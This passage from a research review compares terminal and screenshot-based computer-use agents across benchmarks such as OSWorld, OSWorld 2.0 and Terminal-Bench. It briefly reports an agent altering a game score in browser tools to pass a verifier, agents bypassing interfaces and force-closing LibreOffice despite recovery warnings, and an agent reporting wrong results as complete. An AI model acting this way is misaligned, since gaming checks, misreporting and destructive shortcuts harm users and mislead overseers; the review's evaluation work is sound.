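|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing web pages | 65.3 | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Reproducing charts | 71.2 | 33.6 | 9.1 |
| Average of the other 13 sets | 29.9 | 31.9 | 30.0 |

All of the narrowing came from the two sets in which the agent writes code to match a picture. On the other 13 sets, the average score rose by about five points with both interfaces, from 10.7% to 15.8% by screen and from 40.6% to 45.8% with the text tools. Those 13 sets contain only 260 tasks, which may be too few to reveal a change of a few points in the gap, but there is no sign that the gap is closing in general.

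Even the improvement on web pages may have had little to do with better vision. The scoring gives credit for partial resemblance, and a terminal agent that never saw the pictures got 40.4%. Sonnet 3.5 got only 18.1% working from screenshots, so it probably often failed to produce a usable page. Later versions could gain a lot just by getting some code into the file.

Entering code was a major obstacle for the screenshot agents. One set of tasks required short Python functions. Sonnet 4 clearly knew how to write them, since it completed every task when it could edit files directly, but it completed only 16.7% when it worked through screenshots. Aggarwal and Welleck describe agents typing in the wrong place, getting the indentation wrong and failing to fix these mistakes.

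One paper attributes the agents' poor results mainly to misreading the screen or clicking the wrong thing. In samples of 20 runs per model, at least one such mistake occurred in 95% of GPT-4o's runs, 35% of Sonnet 3.5's and 20% of Sonnet 4's. These figures suggest that the models' vision was improving quickly. But Sonnet 4 fell short on far more than a fifth of the tasks, so most of its failures probably had another cause.

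One possible cause is the limit of 20 steps per task. Aggarwal and Welleck raised the limit to 250 for Sonnet 4 on three sets of bug-repair tasks. The screenshot agent's average rose from 6.7% to 18.3% and the hybrid agent's from 22.2% to 43.3%, so the gap grew from about 16 points to 25. The 20-step limit had therefore restricted the text tools as well, which makes it harder to tell how far apart the two interfaces were in the main comparison.

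Another cause was that Claude did not know what the editor could do. It succeeded at only one of four tasks that involved reorganising a project's code, such as renaming something everywhere it appeared. When Aggarwal and Welleck told it to use the editor's own command for the job, it succeeded at three. The sample is tiny, but the result differs from the desktop study in which detailed directions hardly helped GPT-5.4. A hint probably helps more when it replaces many manual edits with a single command than when it describes a long procedure the agent must still carry out.

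Newer models also made better use of screenshots. When Aggarwal and Welleck secretly blocked an action by Gemini 1.5 Pro, it continued with its plan even though the next screenshot showed no change. Sonnet 4 ignored the screenshot in only one of five such tests. An agent that detects a failed click can try again, so this improvement should matter more as tasks get longer.

There was already no gap when the task was to operate the editor itself, by changing settings or installing extensions. Sonnet 4 scored 56.7% using the screen alone and 48.3% with the text tools added, a difference of less than two tasks in 20. The terminal agent scored 55%. *Programming with Pixels* therefore shows that the screen has a large and persistent disadvantage in writing code, but it provides little evidence about office work.

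### The same operations by screen and by text

Terminal agents and screenshot agents usually differ in which operations they can perform, as well as in how they perform them. In November 2026, Aggarwal and Welleck removed most of the difference in available operations. They had built four applications for visual tasks and entered a screenshot agent in competitions, where it placed between first and sixth. For a subset of tasks, they then also made the applications' operations available through a text API, and each pair of runs used the same model, inputs and operations.

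| Task | Measure | Text API | Screen | Screen minus API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a described place in a 3D scene (VLNVerse) | Runs ending within three metres | 83.9 | 85.2 | +1.3 |
| Finding a place by asking a guide (DialNav) | Runs ending at the destination | 67.4 | 63.4 | −4.0 |
| Marking part of a 3D scan, such as a drawer handle (OpenSUN3D) | Precision of the marked regions | 26.7 | 28.1 | +1.4 |
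| Marking described objects throughout a video (MeViSv2-Text) | Accuracy of marking and of saying whether the object appears | 95.8 | 94.6 | −1.2 |

The scores were within four points of each other, and the screen interface scored higher on two tasks. Aggarwal and Welleck don't give the number of tasks, so it is hard to tell how precise this result is. If there were 100 runs per interface, for example, the difference on DialNav would have a standard error of nearly seven points. The test rules out a gap like the one in *Programming with Pixels*, but any one task could still have a gap of several points.

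The test varies only how the model issues its actions. If a model can choose "move forward" equally well by pressing a key and by writing a function call, using the mouse and keyboard no longer reduces its success much. This is a change from early screenshot agents, whose clicks often missed.

An earlier experiment in *Programming with Pixels* produced a very different result. Aggarwal and Welleck gave three older models, which already had a shell and file editing, extra text commands for things the editor could do on screen, including one that displayed the web page the agent was building. The agents could in principle have done the same things with the mouse, but with the commands their average score rose from 48.1% to 79.5% on reproducing web pages and from 25.3% to 61.6% on charts. Part of the gain may have come from the agents learning from the commands which features existed.

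The November test had less room for such hints, because Aggarwal and Welleck designed the screens for the agent. Each application had a few controls for one job and came with instructions for the agent. Ordinary office software has hundreds of functions spread across menus, and Zhou and colleagues' screenshot agent often failed to find the right one. Equal scores in a simple application don't show that this problem has gone away.

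The tasks also required vision whichever interface the agent used. Most of the difficulty is in recognising a room or a handle, and a text command can't remove that difficulty. On a task such as correcting 400 customer records, almost all the difficulty is in carrying out the operations, so the interface could matter much more.

Giving both agents identical operations removes the terminal agent's main advantage, the ability to combine operations in a program. An agent that calls "turn" and "move" one at a time is closer to a tool-use agent than a terminal agent. The comparison doesn't test loops, scripts or direct access to files, and Aggarwal and Welleck don't report the cost or running time of either interface.

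The test also does not show a trend. Aggarwal and Welleck used Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash and describe the test as a comparison of successive generations. But they publish only one pair of scores for each task, so readers cannot tell whether the newer model had a smaller gap.

### ApprenticeBench

Aggarwal and Welleck's other evidence for convergence is ApprenticeBench, a 2026 benchmark from the company NeoCognition. They cite it as showing that the strongest current agents succeed at least as often through a graphical interface as through APIs, but they give no scores and don't describe the tasks.

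Those details would greatly affect what the result means. In Zhou and colleagues' desktop study, a screenshot agent had the best result until the researchers repaired the text agent's commands. A lead for screenshot agents on ApprenticeBench could likewise reflect their own strength or a weak API, so the citation alone adds little to the evidence.

NeoCognition also has a commercial interest in the subject. According to AI Engineer's *AI agents and specialized intelligence research*, it develops agents meant to become specialists in the environments where they work. Its three founders previously co-authored Mind2Web, a dataset of more than 2,000 tasks on 137 real websites. Chowdhry (2026) reports in *NeoCognition* that the company raised $40 million in seed funding in April. Evidence that agents can work through any screen would presumably help a company whose customers use software without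 good APIs.

The company's chief executive, Yu Su, has a different explanation for why coding agents succeed while agents for other work remain unreliable. In the talk *Intelligence + Continual Learning = Expertise*, Su (2026) distinguishes general intelligence from expertise in a particular workplace, which he thinks agents need to acquire by continuing to learn. If he is right, a stronger model won't be enough to make either interface dependable. Bechard and colleagues' experiment with notes partly fits this view, since a terminal agent that remembered how ServiceNow worked became much cheaper but only slightly more successful.

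### If success rates converge

If the two interfaces reach the same success rate on common tasks, the choice between them may become minor. Aggarwal and Welleck expect a sufficiently capable agent to perform equally well with either, partly because general training has already replaced the special aids that early screenshot agents needed. On this view, success rates should stay equal on longer tasks too, provided the agent has enough time and money to finish.

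The other interpretation starts from the same equality but gives more weight to that condition. If both interfaces work, people will choose the cheaper and faster one, which has usually been text. With three of their four main models, Bechard and colleagues already found that terminal agents had similar success rates to screenshot agents but cost much less. Each additional step costs more when an agent rereads its history, so on this view text's advantage should grow with the length of the task.

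A cheaper agent can also succeed more often on the same budget. Suppose two agents each complete 60% of tasks, but one costs a third as much per attempt. A company could run the cheaper agent three times for the price of running the other once. If the attempts were independent and the company could reliably recognise a correct result, it would complete about 94% of tasks ($1 - 0.4^3$). The gain would be smaller in practice because real agents tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. Retrying is also risky if a failed attempt sends an email or changes a record.

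But the difference in cost also varies. On the long tasks of OSWorld 2.0, StateAct reduced cost far more than HCU did, each compared with a screenshot agent using the same model. Developers can also make screenshot agents faster by batching actions, as *cua-speedrun* showed.

Equal scores on short tasks are weak evidence that terminal and screenshot agents would perform equally well on long ones, especially when the scores are near 100%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August, working from screenshots without an accessibility tree or code. Even a much better terminal agent could lead it by at most 14 points on the same tasks.

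Small differences can also grow as tasks get longer. Suppose a terminal agent completes 98% of short jobs and a screenshot agent completes 96%, a difference that most of these studies are too small to detect. If a longer task consists of ten such jobs and neither agent can repair a mistake, the terminal agent completes about 82% of the long tasks and the screenshot agent about 66%. Repair could shrink or reverse this gap, since a screenshot agent automatically sees the result of its work.

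The few direct tests on long tasks gave conflicting results. Text did far better on Baidu's long office tasks, but the model in that study was weak at using the screen. On OSWorld 2.0, adding text interfaces to strong screenshot agents produced gains so small that they could be due to chance. None of these studies tested successive versions of a model, so they can't show whether the gap on long tasks is closing.

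Strong models can still do badly on long tasks when they work through the screen. Snorkel AI's *Cua-Bench* tested a leading screenshot agent on 25 tasks in KiCad, a program for designing electronic circuits. The agent completed four, each a change to a single component in an existing diagram. It completed none of the 16 tasks that required building a circuit from scratch. In 16 of the 21 failed runs, it reached the step limit without reporting that it had finished, and in the other five it reported a wrong result as complete. KiCad saves its diagrams as structured text, so a terminal agent could attempt the same tasks, but Snorkel AI tested only a screenshot agent.

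## Scores on separate terminal and screen benchmarks

The best-known scores for computer agents come from benchmarks that are each built around one interface, so they can't show which interface is better. As a screenshot agent, GPT-5.5 completed about 78% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified and 13% of those in its harder successor, OSWorld 2.0. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) reports that, as a terminal agent, GPT-5.5 completed 58% of a 36-task sample of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Its OSWorld-Verified score is 20 points above its terminal score, and its OSWorld 2.0 score is 45 points below it. The same model produced all three scores, and most of the difference between them comes from the tasks.

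### OSWorld from 2024 to 2026

OSWorld gives an agent a working desktop, usually Ubuntu Linux, and 369 tasks such as adding page numbers to a document or filling the background of a picture with green. A script then checks the final state. In the original design (*OSWorld*, 2024), agents could receive screenshots, the accessibility tree and other text such as terminal output. They acted by writing code like `.click(300, 540)`.

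XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, runs the benchmark. Its *OSWorld* project page gives a success rate of 12.24% for the best model in 2024 and 72.36% for people. The table shows how scores have risen since. The 38.1% score comes from *OSUniverse* (2025), and the later scores come from Yutori's copy of the official results.

| Date | Agent | Success rate | Separate way to run code |
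|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best model in the original study | 12.2% | – |
| May 2025 | Best reported result | 38.1% | – |
| Mid-2025 | CoAct-1 | 60.8% | Yes |
| December 2025 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5, ten attempts | 72.6% | Yes |
| April 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B | 80.4% | No |
| July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% | Yes |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | No |

Agent S3 was the first agent to match the human score of 72.36%, according to its developer, Simular. But it made ten attempts at each task and chose among them. With a single attempt, it averaged 66.0%. On the official list, no agent that used only the screen and made one attempt per task passed the human score until April 2026.

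The tasks also changed in July 2025, when the researchers fixed about 300 reported problems and renamed the benchmark OSWorld-Verified. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes vague instructions, websites that blocked automated visitors, and verifiers that rejected correct work. One verifier accepted only one of two ways to handle the empty line between two paragraphs, although both met the request. Repairs like these raise scores even when the agents have not improved.

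The human score comes from the original tasks, which were somewhat harder than the ones given to recent agents that outscore people. The human testers were also college students, some of whom probably had to learn unfamiliar programs during the test. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would perform against an experienced office worker.

Step limits also affect scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. That 20-point range is larger than most of the differences between interfaces in the controlled studies.

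### How much of OSWorld needs the screen

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, examined what each OSWorld task requires. About 15% of the tasks, such as force-quitting a frozen program, need only a terminal. In another 30%, an agent can replace much of the clicking with terminal commands and Python scripts. For example, to fill each blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value from the cell above, the agent has to find out which file is open, but a short script can do the rest.

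These figures are estimates, since one person classified all the tasks and a second person reviewed only a sample. But they are enough to estimate how many of the OSWorld tasks that need the screen an agent must have completed to get its score. An agent that completed every task that code can largely handle, and no others, would score about 45%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 43.9% in July 2025, so in principle it could have reached that score without completing any task that needs much use of the screen. Claude Fable 5 scored 86%, so even if it completed all of the code-friendly tasks, it must also have completed about 41 of the remaining 55 percentage points, or about three quarters of the tasks that do need the screen.

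OSWorld scores below 45% are therefore weak evidence about clicking, while scores above 80% show that an agent can operate ordinary programs through their windows. Neither shows how the agent did its work, because a model without a code tool can still open a terminal window and type into it. Epoch AI found that Claude Sonnet 4 took a similar route when it had to collect contact details in a spreadsheet, installing two Python packages for handling tables.

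Agents with a separate way to run code have tended to score higher. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% by itself and 81.5% in Pointer Agent, a harness that lets it run code. The gap is too large to be chance, but the harness may also have added planning or checking.

The top scores also have little room to rise. Epoch AI judged that about 10% of the tasks have serious errors, such as a wrong reference answer, and that another 10% or so depend on live websites. For *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal and colleagues chose 50 tasks that don't depend on the internet to represent the benchmark. Four configurations of three models tied for the top score of 91.6%. GPT-6 Astra, at its low reasoning setting, attempted each of the 50 tasks five times. It passed 42 of them every time and failed six every time. Some of those six may be faulty, in which case a better agent couldn't pass them either.

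Verifiers on other screen benchmarks make mistakes too. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and found that a substantial share of those scores were wrong. The audit left out runs scored as successes, so it can't show whether overall scores are too low or too high.

### OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0*, released in June 2026, replaces short tasks with 108 complete workflows. A skilled person takes a median of about 1.6 hours to finish one, compared with two minutes for a task in the original benchmark. To file an expense claim in one workflow, the agent has to read the company's rules, gather receipts from email and bank records, and take the employee's details from an old report. A new email may change the task halfway through, and the agent has to ask the user about inconsistent evidence.

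A workflow counts as a success only if the agent passes all of its checks, of which there are 27 on average.

| Model at launch | Success rate | Partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2 |

The first three models could send several actions per step, and the other two could send only one. With 108 tasks, the differences among the top three could be due to chance, but the gap between these scores and those on OSWorld-Verified is much too large to be explained that way. MiniMax M3 scored 75.2% on OSWorld-Verified but completed only about five of the 108 tasks here.

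Strict scoring explains part of this drop. An agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each of 27 checks would pass all of them only 25% of the time. But partial scores of around 50% show that the agents also missed large parts of the work.

The researchers inspected the runs and found that agents lost track of instructions, overlooked messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and submitted work without checking it. They concluded that these were bigger problems than basic clicking and coding. The agents spent less than 7% of their effort detecting and repairing their own mistakes.

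A purchase-order task shows how this happens with either style of work. The agent had to add approved purchases to a workbook while colleagues changed the budget and the list of approved vendors in a team chat. GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying file directly, which made it easier to break the document, and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 worked closer to the visible program and kept the workbook intact, but it still missed one of the approvals.

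Some failures come from relying on screenshots. In a travel-booking task, an advertisement kept moving around the page. The agent clicked where it had seen the close button, but the button had already moved. People close such ads easily. A shorter delay between screenshot and click would help, as would access to the page's code.

The models tested on OSWorld 2.0 received only screenshots, but terminal commands made up 24.7% of their actions, compared with 27.4% for clicks. They presumably typed these commands into a terminal window on the desktop. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, APIs and files, while Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between those and the graphical interface. The screenshot agent that StateAct slightly outperformed on this benchmark could therefore use a terminal too, though awkwardly, which may be one reason their scores were so close.

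Letting agents use code also led them to take shortcuts. In about a third of the 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the agent bypassed the interface that a user would see, for example by reading an application's hidden data through the browser. Some of these shortcuts would suit the user, but others caused harm. For example, an agent that met an unexpected prompt repeatedly shut down LibreOffice and ignored its warnings about recovering documents.

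### Newer scores, and a partial score called a success rate

In August 2026, Simular announced that its agent Sai had achieved a 73% "success rate" on OSWorld 2.0. The chart in Simular's *Sai tops OSWorld 2.0, beating GPT and Opus with lower costs* (2026) labels this a partial score, so it doesn't mean that Sai finished 73% of the workflows. The right comparison is therefore Opus 4.8's 54.8% at launch, rather than 20.6%, and Sai's score is still a large improvement.

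Sai is also a hybrid agent, because it writes code and operates the screen. One task was to reach a target score in Chrome's dinosaur game, in which the player jumps over obstacles. Sai wrote a program that watched the screen and pressed the jump key, and it finished in 23 turns. GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote such a program but typed it into a terminal window through simulated keystrokes, and took 46 turns. Claude Opus 4.7 took 201 turns and finally changed the score in the browser's developer tools, which an older version of the verifier accepted. Simular chose this example to promote its product, but it shows that running code directly can save many turns even on a task that seems entirely visual.

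GPT-6 Astra has since scored 76.9% in *cua-speedrun*, slightly higher than Sai but on a different selection of tasks. This is again a partial score. Strict success rates are much lower. For example, Claude Opus 5 reached 31.4% from screenshots in *Hybrid Computer Use*. The best screenshot agents have probably improved since June, though a rise from 20.6% to 31.4% on 108 tasks is less than two standard errors.

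Mean partial scores and success rates are close on short tasks. At its low setting, GPT-6 Astra had a mean partial score of 90.8% on OSWorld and a success rate of 87.2%. On long workflows the two measures can differ by more than 30 points, so an OSWorld 2.0 score is hard to interpret without knowing which one it uses.

Even two partial scores on OSWorld 2.0 may not be comparable. MiniMax M3 earned 22.3% in the original evaluation and 4.1% in *cua-speedrun*, which ran only 52 of the tasks, on its own infrastructure. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) gave its agent a shell as well as the screen. It also used Qwen3.7-Plus to simulate the user and judge open-ended results, whereas the original evaluation used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both. An AI judge decides about 12% of the total score, so a more lenient judge could raise the total by several points.

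### How often clicks go wrong

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates individual steps, since a final score can't show whether an agent misplaced a click or misunderstood the task. The researchers wrote 305 long tasks and divided them into 2,814 subgoals, most of which an agent can attempt only after completing the earlier ones. GPT-5.6 Sol then judged whether each step brought the agent closer to its current subgoal. The table shows how often steps did so.

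| Model | All steps | Clicks | Dragging and moving | Keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.6% | 92.5% | 74.3% | 92.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86.5% | 89.0% | 73.9% | 92.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.7% | 86.3% | 41.0% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.9% | 86.9% | 66.5% | 73.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 54.5% | 41.9% | 38.7% | 54.8% |
| MiniMax M3 | 49.7% | 39.0% | 24.2% | 78.2% |

These rates don't give the share of errors due to clicking, which also depends on how many of the steps were clicks. But they do show whether clicks cause more or less than their share. If $f$ is the fraction of steps that are clicks, the fraction of unproductive steps that are clicks is

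$$f \times \frac{1 - \text{productive share of clicks}}{1 - \text{productive share of all steps}}$$

Clicks account for $0.81f$ of the unproductive steps for Claude Opus 5, $0.62f$ for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.21f$ for MiniMax M3, where $f$ is the share of all steps that are clicks. If half of all steps were clicks, these shares would be 41%, 31% and 61%. Clicking is therefore one of the more dependable actions of the strongest models, but a weakness of some open models. Dragging is still harder than clicking for nearly all the models, although it improved greatly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

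A click may be unproductive because the agent chose the wrong button, even if it hit that button accurately. The AI judge was also less reliable on progress than on most other questions, and it agreed with human labels clearly less often than a second person did. Errors by the judge could account for a difference of a few points between two Claude models, but not for the large difference between the best and worst models.

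MiniMax M3's results support Epoch AI's warning about the original benchmark. Fewer than two in five of its clicks on these tasks were productive, and Wang and colleagues describe it missing the button that closes a window. It still scored 75.2% on OSWorld-Verified, but on OSWorld-Pro it finished all the feasible subgoals in only 28.9% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rate, 77.7%.

Strong models wasted effort in other ways. Claude Opus 5 once took 59 steps unrelated to its goal in a task whose subgoals it eventually completed. When a subgoal was impossible, for example because a menu option didn't exist, Opus 5 stopped after an average of 9.5 steps, while Claude Sonnet 5 continued for about 40.

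### The speed of screenshot agents

The fastest screenshot agents are now about as quick as people on OSWorld's short tasks, despite such agents' reputation for being slow. Aggarwal and colleagues ran all their agents on the same kind of virtual machine and timed them from receiving the instruction to stopping. Claude Opus 5 took an average of 86 seconds and GPT-6 Astra took 90, both at low reasoning settings. The median time for people on the original set of tasks was 112 seconds. The comparison is rough because the task sets aren't identical and a median isn't directly comparable with an average.

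Speed varies widely among agents with the same score. Kimi K3 at its highest reasoning setting matched GPT-6 Astra's score of 89.6% but took 444 seconds per task, compared with 101 for GPT-6 Astra. The faster models differed mainly in producing less text and taking fewer steps.

The procedure also affects how long a task takes, even for one model. One OSWorld task was to tidy a column of film titles in a spreadsheet. In one run, GPT-6 Astra entered formulas in successive rows and took 97 seconds. In another, it filled the whole column with one formula and took 40 seconds. Both runs passed. The second run handled many rows with one instruction, much as a terminal agent does with a loop.

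On the long workflows of OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra took about 15 minutes per task and earned a partial score of 75.0%. Gemini 3.8 Flash took 34 minutes and scored 59.9%, and Kimi K3 took 80 minutes and scored 28.5%. The median workflow takes a person 1.6 hours, but these agents often left the job unfinished, so their times don't show how long they would need to finish it.

The study included no terminal agents. In the *OpenComputer* comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took more than four times as long using the screen as using the terminal. Newer screenshot agents may well have narrowed that gap, but newer models could also have made terminal agents faster. Only testing both kinds of agent on the same tasks would show which effect is larger.

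### Terminal-Bench and its technical tasks

Terminal-Bench is the best-known test of terminal agents. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks in 16 categories. Each task runs in its own container, an isolated copy of a Linux system. The benchmark's standard agent, Terminus-2, sends keystrokes to a terminal session and reads the text that comes back.

Most of the tasks are technical. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists 20 of them with their official categories. Eleven are software engineering or debugging tasks, and most of the rest involve mathematics, scientific computing or machine learning. Their names include `fix-ocaml-gc`, `cobol-modernization` and `largest-eigenval`. Only one, `financial-document-processor`, sounds like ordinary office work.

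A high score on Terminal-Bench shows that an agent can do difficult technical work in a shell, but not whether it could prepare a presentation or sort out a travel booking. *TerminalWorld* (2026) argues that the tasks in terminal benchmarks also often differ from developers' routine work, and builds its own tasks from recordings of people using terminals.

Terminal-Bench scores may also understate how well terminal agents do simpler work. GPT-5.5 scored 58% on tasks such as repairing compilers and writing compression programs, which most computer users couldn't begin, while a typical OSWorld task takes a student two minutes. Its higher OSWorld score of 78% therefore doesn't show that it works better through the screen.

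### Terminal agents outside programming

TUA-Bench, from June 2026, comes closer to general computer use. Its 120 tasks for terminal agents include work with documents, email and web research. The best score was 65.8%, with a standard error of about four points.

The result suggests that terminal agents can do a good deal of office work without clicking. About a third of the tasks were left unfinished, though, so a company would need to check the results if it gave an agent this kind of work. The result is consistent with the business-software study by Bechard and colleagues, which used different tasks and in which most terminal agents completed between 70% and 80% of them.

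A score on a terminal benchmark doesn't measure how much of people's computer work can be done from a terminal, because the benchmark's designers choose tasks that a terminal agent can attempt. Automatic scoring narrows the choice further. *AgBench* (2026) combines tasks from TUA-Bench, Terminal-Bench and GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, to compare how well personal computers run agents. It accepts only tasks with fixed inputs and results that a program can verify, and it excludes any that need a person's judgement or participation. Work with files and numbers meets those conditions more easily than conversations or visual design.

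*Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark of professional work, gives a rough idea of what such a selection may omit. It lets agents use a shell, files, APIs, the web and graphical programs. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that 34% of the public tasks in *Agents' Last Exam* list graphical software as the main tool. That share depends on the designers' choices. A capable terminal agent might also complete some of these tasks, because some of the programs probably have scripting interfaces.

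### Time horizons by domain

Researchers sometimes compare progress in different fields by an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the agent completes half the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in 2025 that agents had a far shorter horizon for operating a computer through its screen than for writing software. OSWorld's results from that summer fit this finding. The median task took people two minutes, and the best single model completed 44% of tasks, which suggests a horizon of about two minutes or slightly less.

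That estimate is now out of date. Screenshot agents complete well over 80% of the same tasks, so their horizon has grown beyond what OSWorld can measure. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the workflows that take a person less than 45 minutes, and no model shown completed any that take more than 163 minutes. The horizon of mid-2026 models on this kind of work was therefore probably well below 45 minutes.

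A time horizon may be a poor summary of computer use. In Kwa and colleagues' study of software tasks, success depended mainly on how long a person would need. On OSWorld 2.0, longer workflows took agents more steps, but many short ones were also hard. Of the workflows that a person could finish in under half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents (an average partial score above 70%) and 44% were hard (below 30%). Some of the hard ones required quick reactions to a changing screen or a careful look at an edited video. *OSWorld 2.0* concludes that trends measured on software carry over only partly to general computer use.

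The scoring also affects the horizon. If a run must pass all 27 checks, an agent that makes one small mistake in an hour's work fails, just like an agent that did nothing. If passing half the checks were enough, the same runs would give a much longer horizon. Comparing screen work with software is therefore fair only if the criteria for success are about equally strict in both.

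## Case reports and observations of agents in use

Benchmark tasks have to suit an automatic verifier, and much everyday work doesn't. Company trials, users' votes, personal accounts and commercial products give some idea of how agents perform outside benchmarks. This evidence is less controlled, and much of it comes from people with something to sell.

### One job in an admin panel

*Computer use is 45x More Expensive Than Structured APIs* describes a small test by Reflex, which makes a framework for building web applications. The test used a shop's admin panel with 900 customers, 600 orders and 324 reviews. The agent had to find the customer named Smith with the most orders, accept all of that customer's pending reviews, and mark the most recent pending order as delivered.

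Both agents ran on Claude Sonnet. The screenshot agent operated the panel through browser-use, a program that lets a model control a browser. The tool-use agent called tools such as `list_customers` and `update_order`, which ran the same functions as the buttons on the page. Reflex also tried the smaller model Claude Haiku with these tools.

| Average per run | Screen, Sonnet | API, Sonnet | API, Haiku |
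|---|---|---|---|
| Steps or calls | 53 | 8 | 8 |
| Input tokens | 551,000 | 12,150 | 9,500 |
| Output tokens | 38,000 | 930 | 820 |
| Time | 1,003 s | 20 s | 8 s |

The screenshot agent took 6.6 times as many steps as the API agent with Sonnet and read 6.8 times as many tokens at each step. In total it read about 45 times as many tokens, which is the figure in the title, and wrote about 41 times as many. Without caching, it would therefore cost between 41 and 45 times as much, whatever the price per token.

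The screenshot agent needed help to finish the task. Reflex first gave both agents the same six-sentence request, and the API agent completed it in eight calls. The screenshot agent accepted one of the four pending reviews and moved on without scrolling down to the other three, which were below the visible part of the page. The API agent had received the full list and a page count.

Reflex then wrote 14 numbered instructions for the screenshot agent, naming the menu items, tabs and form fields to use. With these, the agent completed the task. The token counts don't include the work of writing them. A company that repeats the job every day can spread that work over many runs, but writing instructions makes little sense for a job that comes up once.

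Reflex's agent did not know that the page continued, and instructions can supply a fact like that more easily than they can make an agent careful. Detailed directions hardly helped GPT-5.4 in Zhou and colleagues' desktop study, where the model was not missing a particular fact.

A better model might well have avoided this failure, although Reflex argues otherwise because the agent had no sign that the page was incomplete. Reflex also mentions page controls that a screenshot agent has to interpret, and a model can learn to look for the end of a list before acting on it. The failure still shows a weakness of screenshots, since an agent can mistake the visible part of a list for the whole.

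The screenshot agent also varied between runs, although the model, task and instructions stayed the same. It took 43 to 68 steps, 407,000 to 751,000 input tokens, and 12 to 21 minutes, while the API agent made eight calls every time. Reflex ran the screenshot agent only three times, which is too few to measure the difference between the agents precisely. But the difference on this task was clearly large, since even the screenshot run with the fewest input tokens used about 33 times as many as the API agent.

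The figure comes from one task and one browser program, so how far it applies to other work is much less certain. The screenshot agent used about 10,400 input tokens per step, several times Anthropic's estimate for a single screenshot, so a leaner harness might have cut the cost considerably. The API agent also had nearly ideal tools, built from the application's own functions. Reflex has an interest in the result, because its framework includes a plugin that generates such an API automatically.

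Bechard and colleagues' much larger study is a better guide to the usual saving. Their browser agents cost two to eight times as much as their terminal agents. With Sonnet, the browser agent cost 22 times as much as the agent with a single API tool. A factor of 45 is plausible for simple work on records, but a company shouldn't expect it in general. Reflex itself recommends screenshot agents for software that a company can't modify, such as old systems and other vendors' products.

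### Does the interface fix the number of steps?

Reflex also predicts that better models will make each step cheaper but will not reduce the number of steps, because the interface determines that number.

Its own results don't fit this well, since the longest screen run took over 50% more steps than the shortest. Models can also batch several actions into one step, and in *cua-speedrun* extra reasoning cut one model's steps by over 40% with no change to the interface.

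Screenshot agents have also become much faster on long tasks. In simulations for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the new model took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its partial score was 72.6%, up from 65.7%. OpenAI reports times but not step counts, so this is only indirect evidence against Reflex's prediction.

The number of API calls isn't fixed. Eight calls would be consistent with three look-ups, four accepted reviews and one updated order. A terminal agent could accept the reviews and update the order in a single script, so it might need only two or three steps for the same job.

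A weaker version of the claim, that the interface sets a minimum number of observations, is more convincing. If a list covers four screens and the software has no filter or bulk command, a screenshot agent has to look at all four. But 53 steps is probably far above the minimum for accepting four reviews and updating one order, so better models and harnesses could still eliminate many of them.

### Tasks that users set and judged

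In *Computer Agent Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let users supply the tasks. A user chose a Windows or Ubuntu desktop, added any files or websites the task needed, and typed a request. Two unnamed agents attempted it on identical virtual machines. The user watched recordings of both, chose the better agent or declared a tie, and marked whether each had done the task correctly.

The researchers kept 2,201 of 3,418 votes after removing duplicates, unsuitable requests and faulty runs. From these they calculated a rating for each of 12 agents. If one agent's rating is $D$ points higher than another's, the model behind the ratings gives it this chance of winning a comparison:

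$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

The table shows seven of the agents. Six worked only through the screen. The other, CoAct-1, is a hybrid agent with separate models for programming and clicking.

| Agent | Rating | Votes | Correct, according to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1167 | 416 | 52.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1140 | 507 | 52.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 1092 | 533 | 49.9% |
| Operator | 1064 | 511 | 37.4% |
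| CoAct-1 | 1043 | 110 | 41.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1002 | 108 | 34.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 829 | 377 | 11.8% |

Newer models have replaced all of these, so the percentages are only of historical interest, but the order is more informative. CoAct-1 was well ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 on OSWorld, but the ratings imply that users would prefer Claude Sonnet 4 about two times in three. The other changes were smaller. Of the five screenshot agents on both lists, the first and last were the same, and the middle three changed places.

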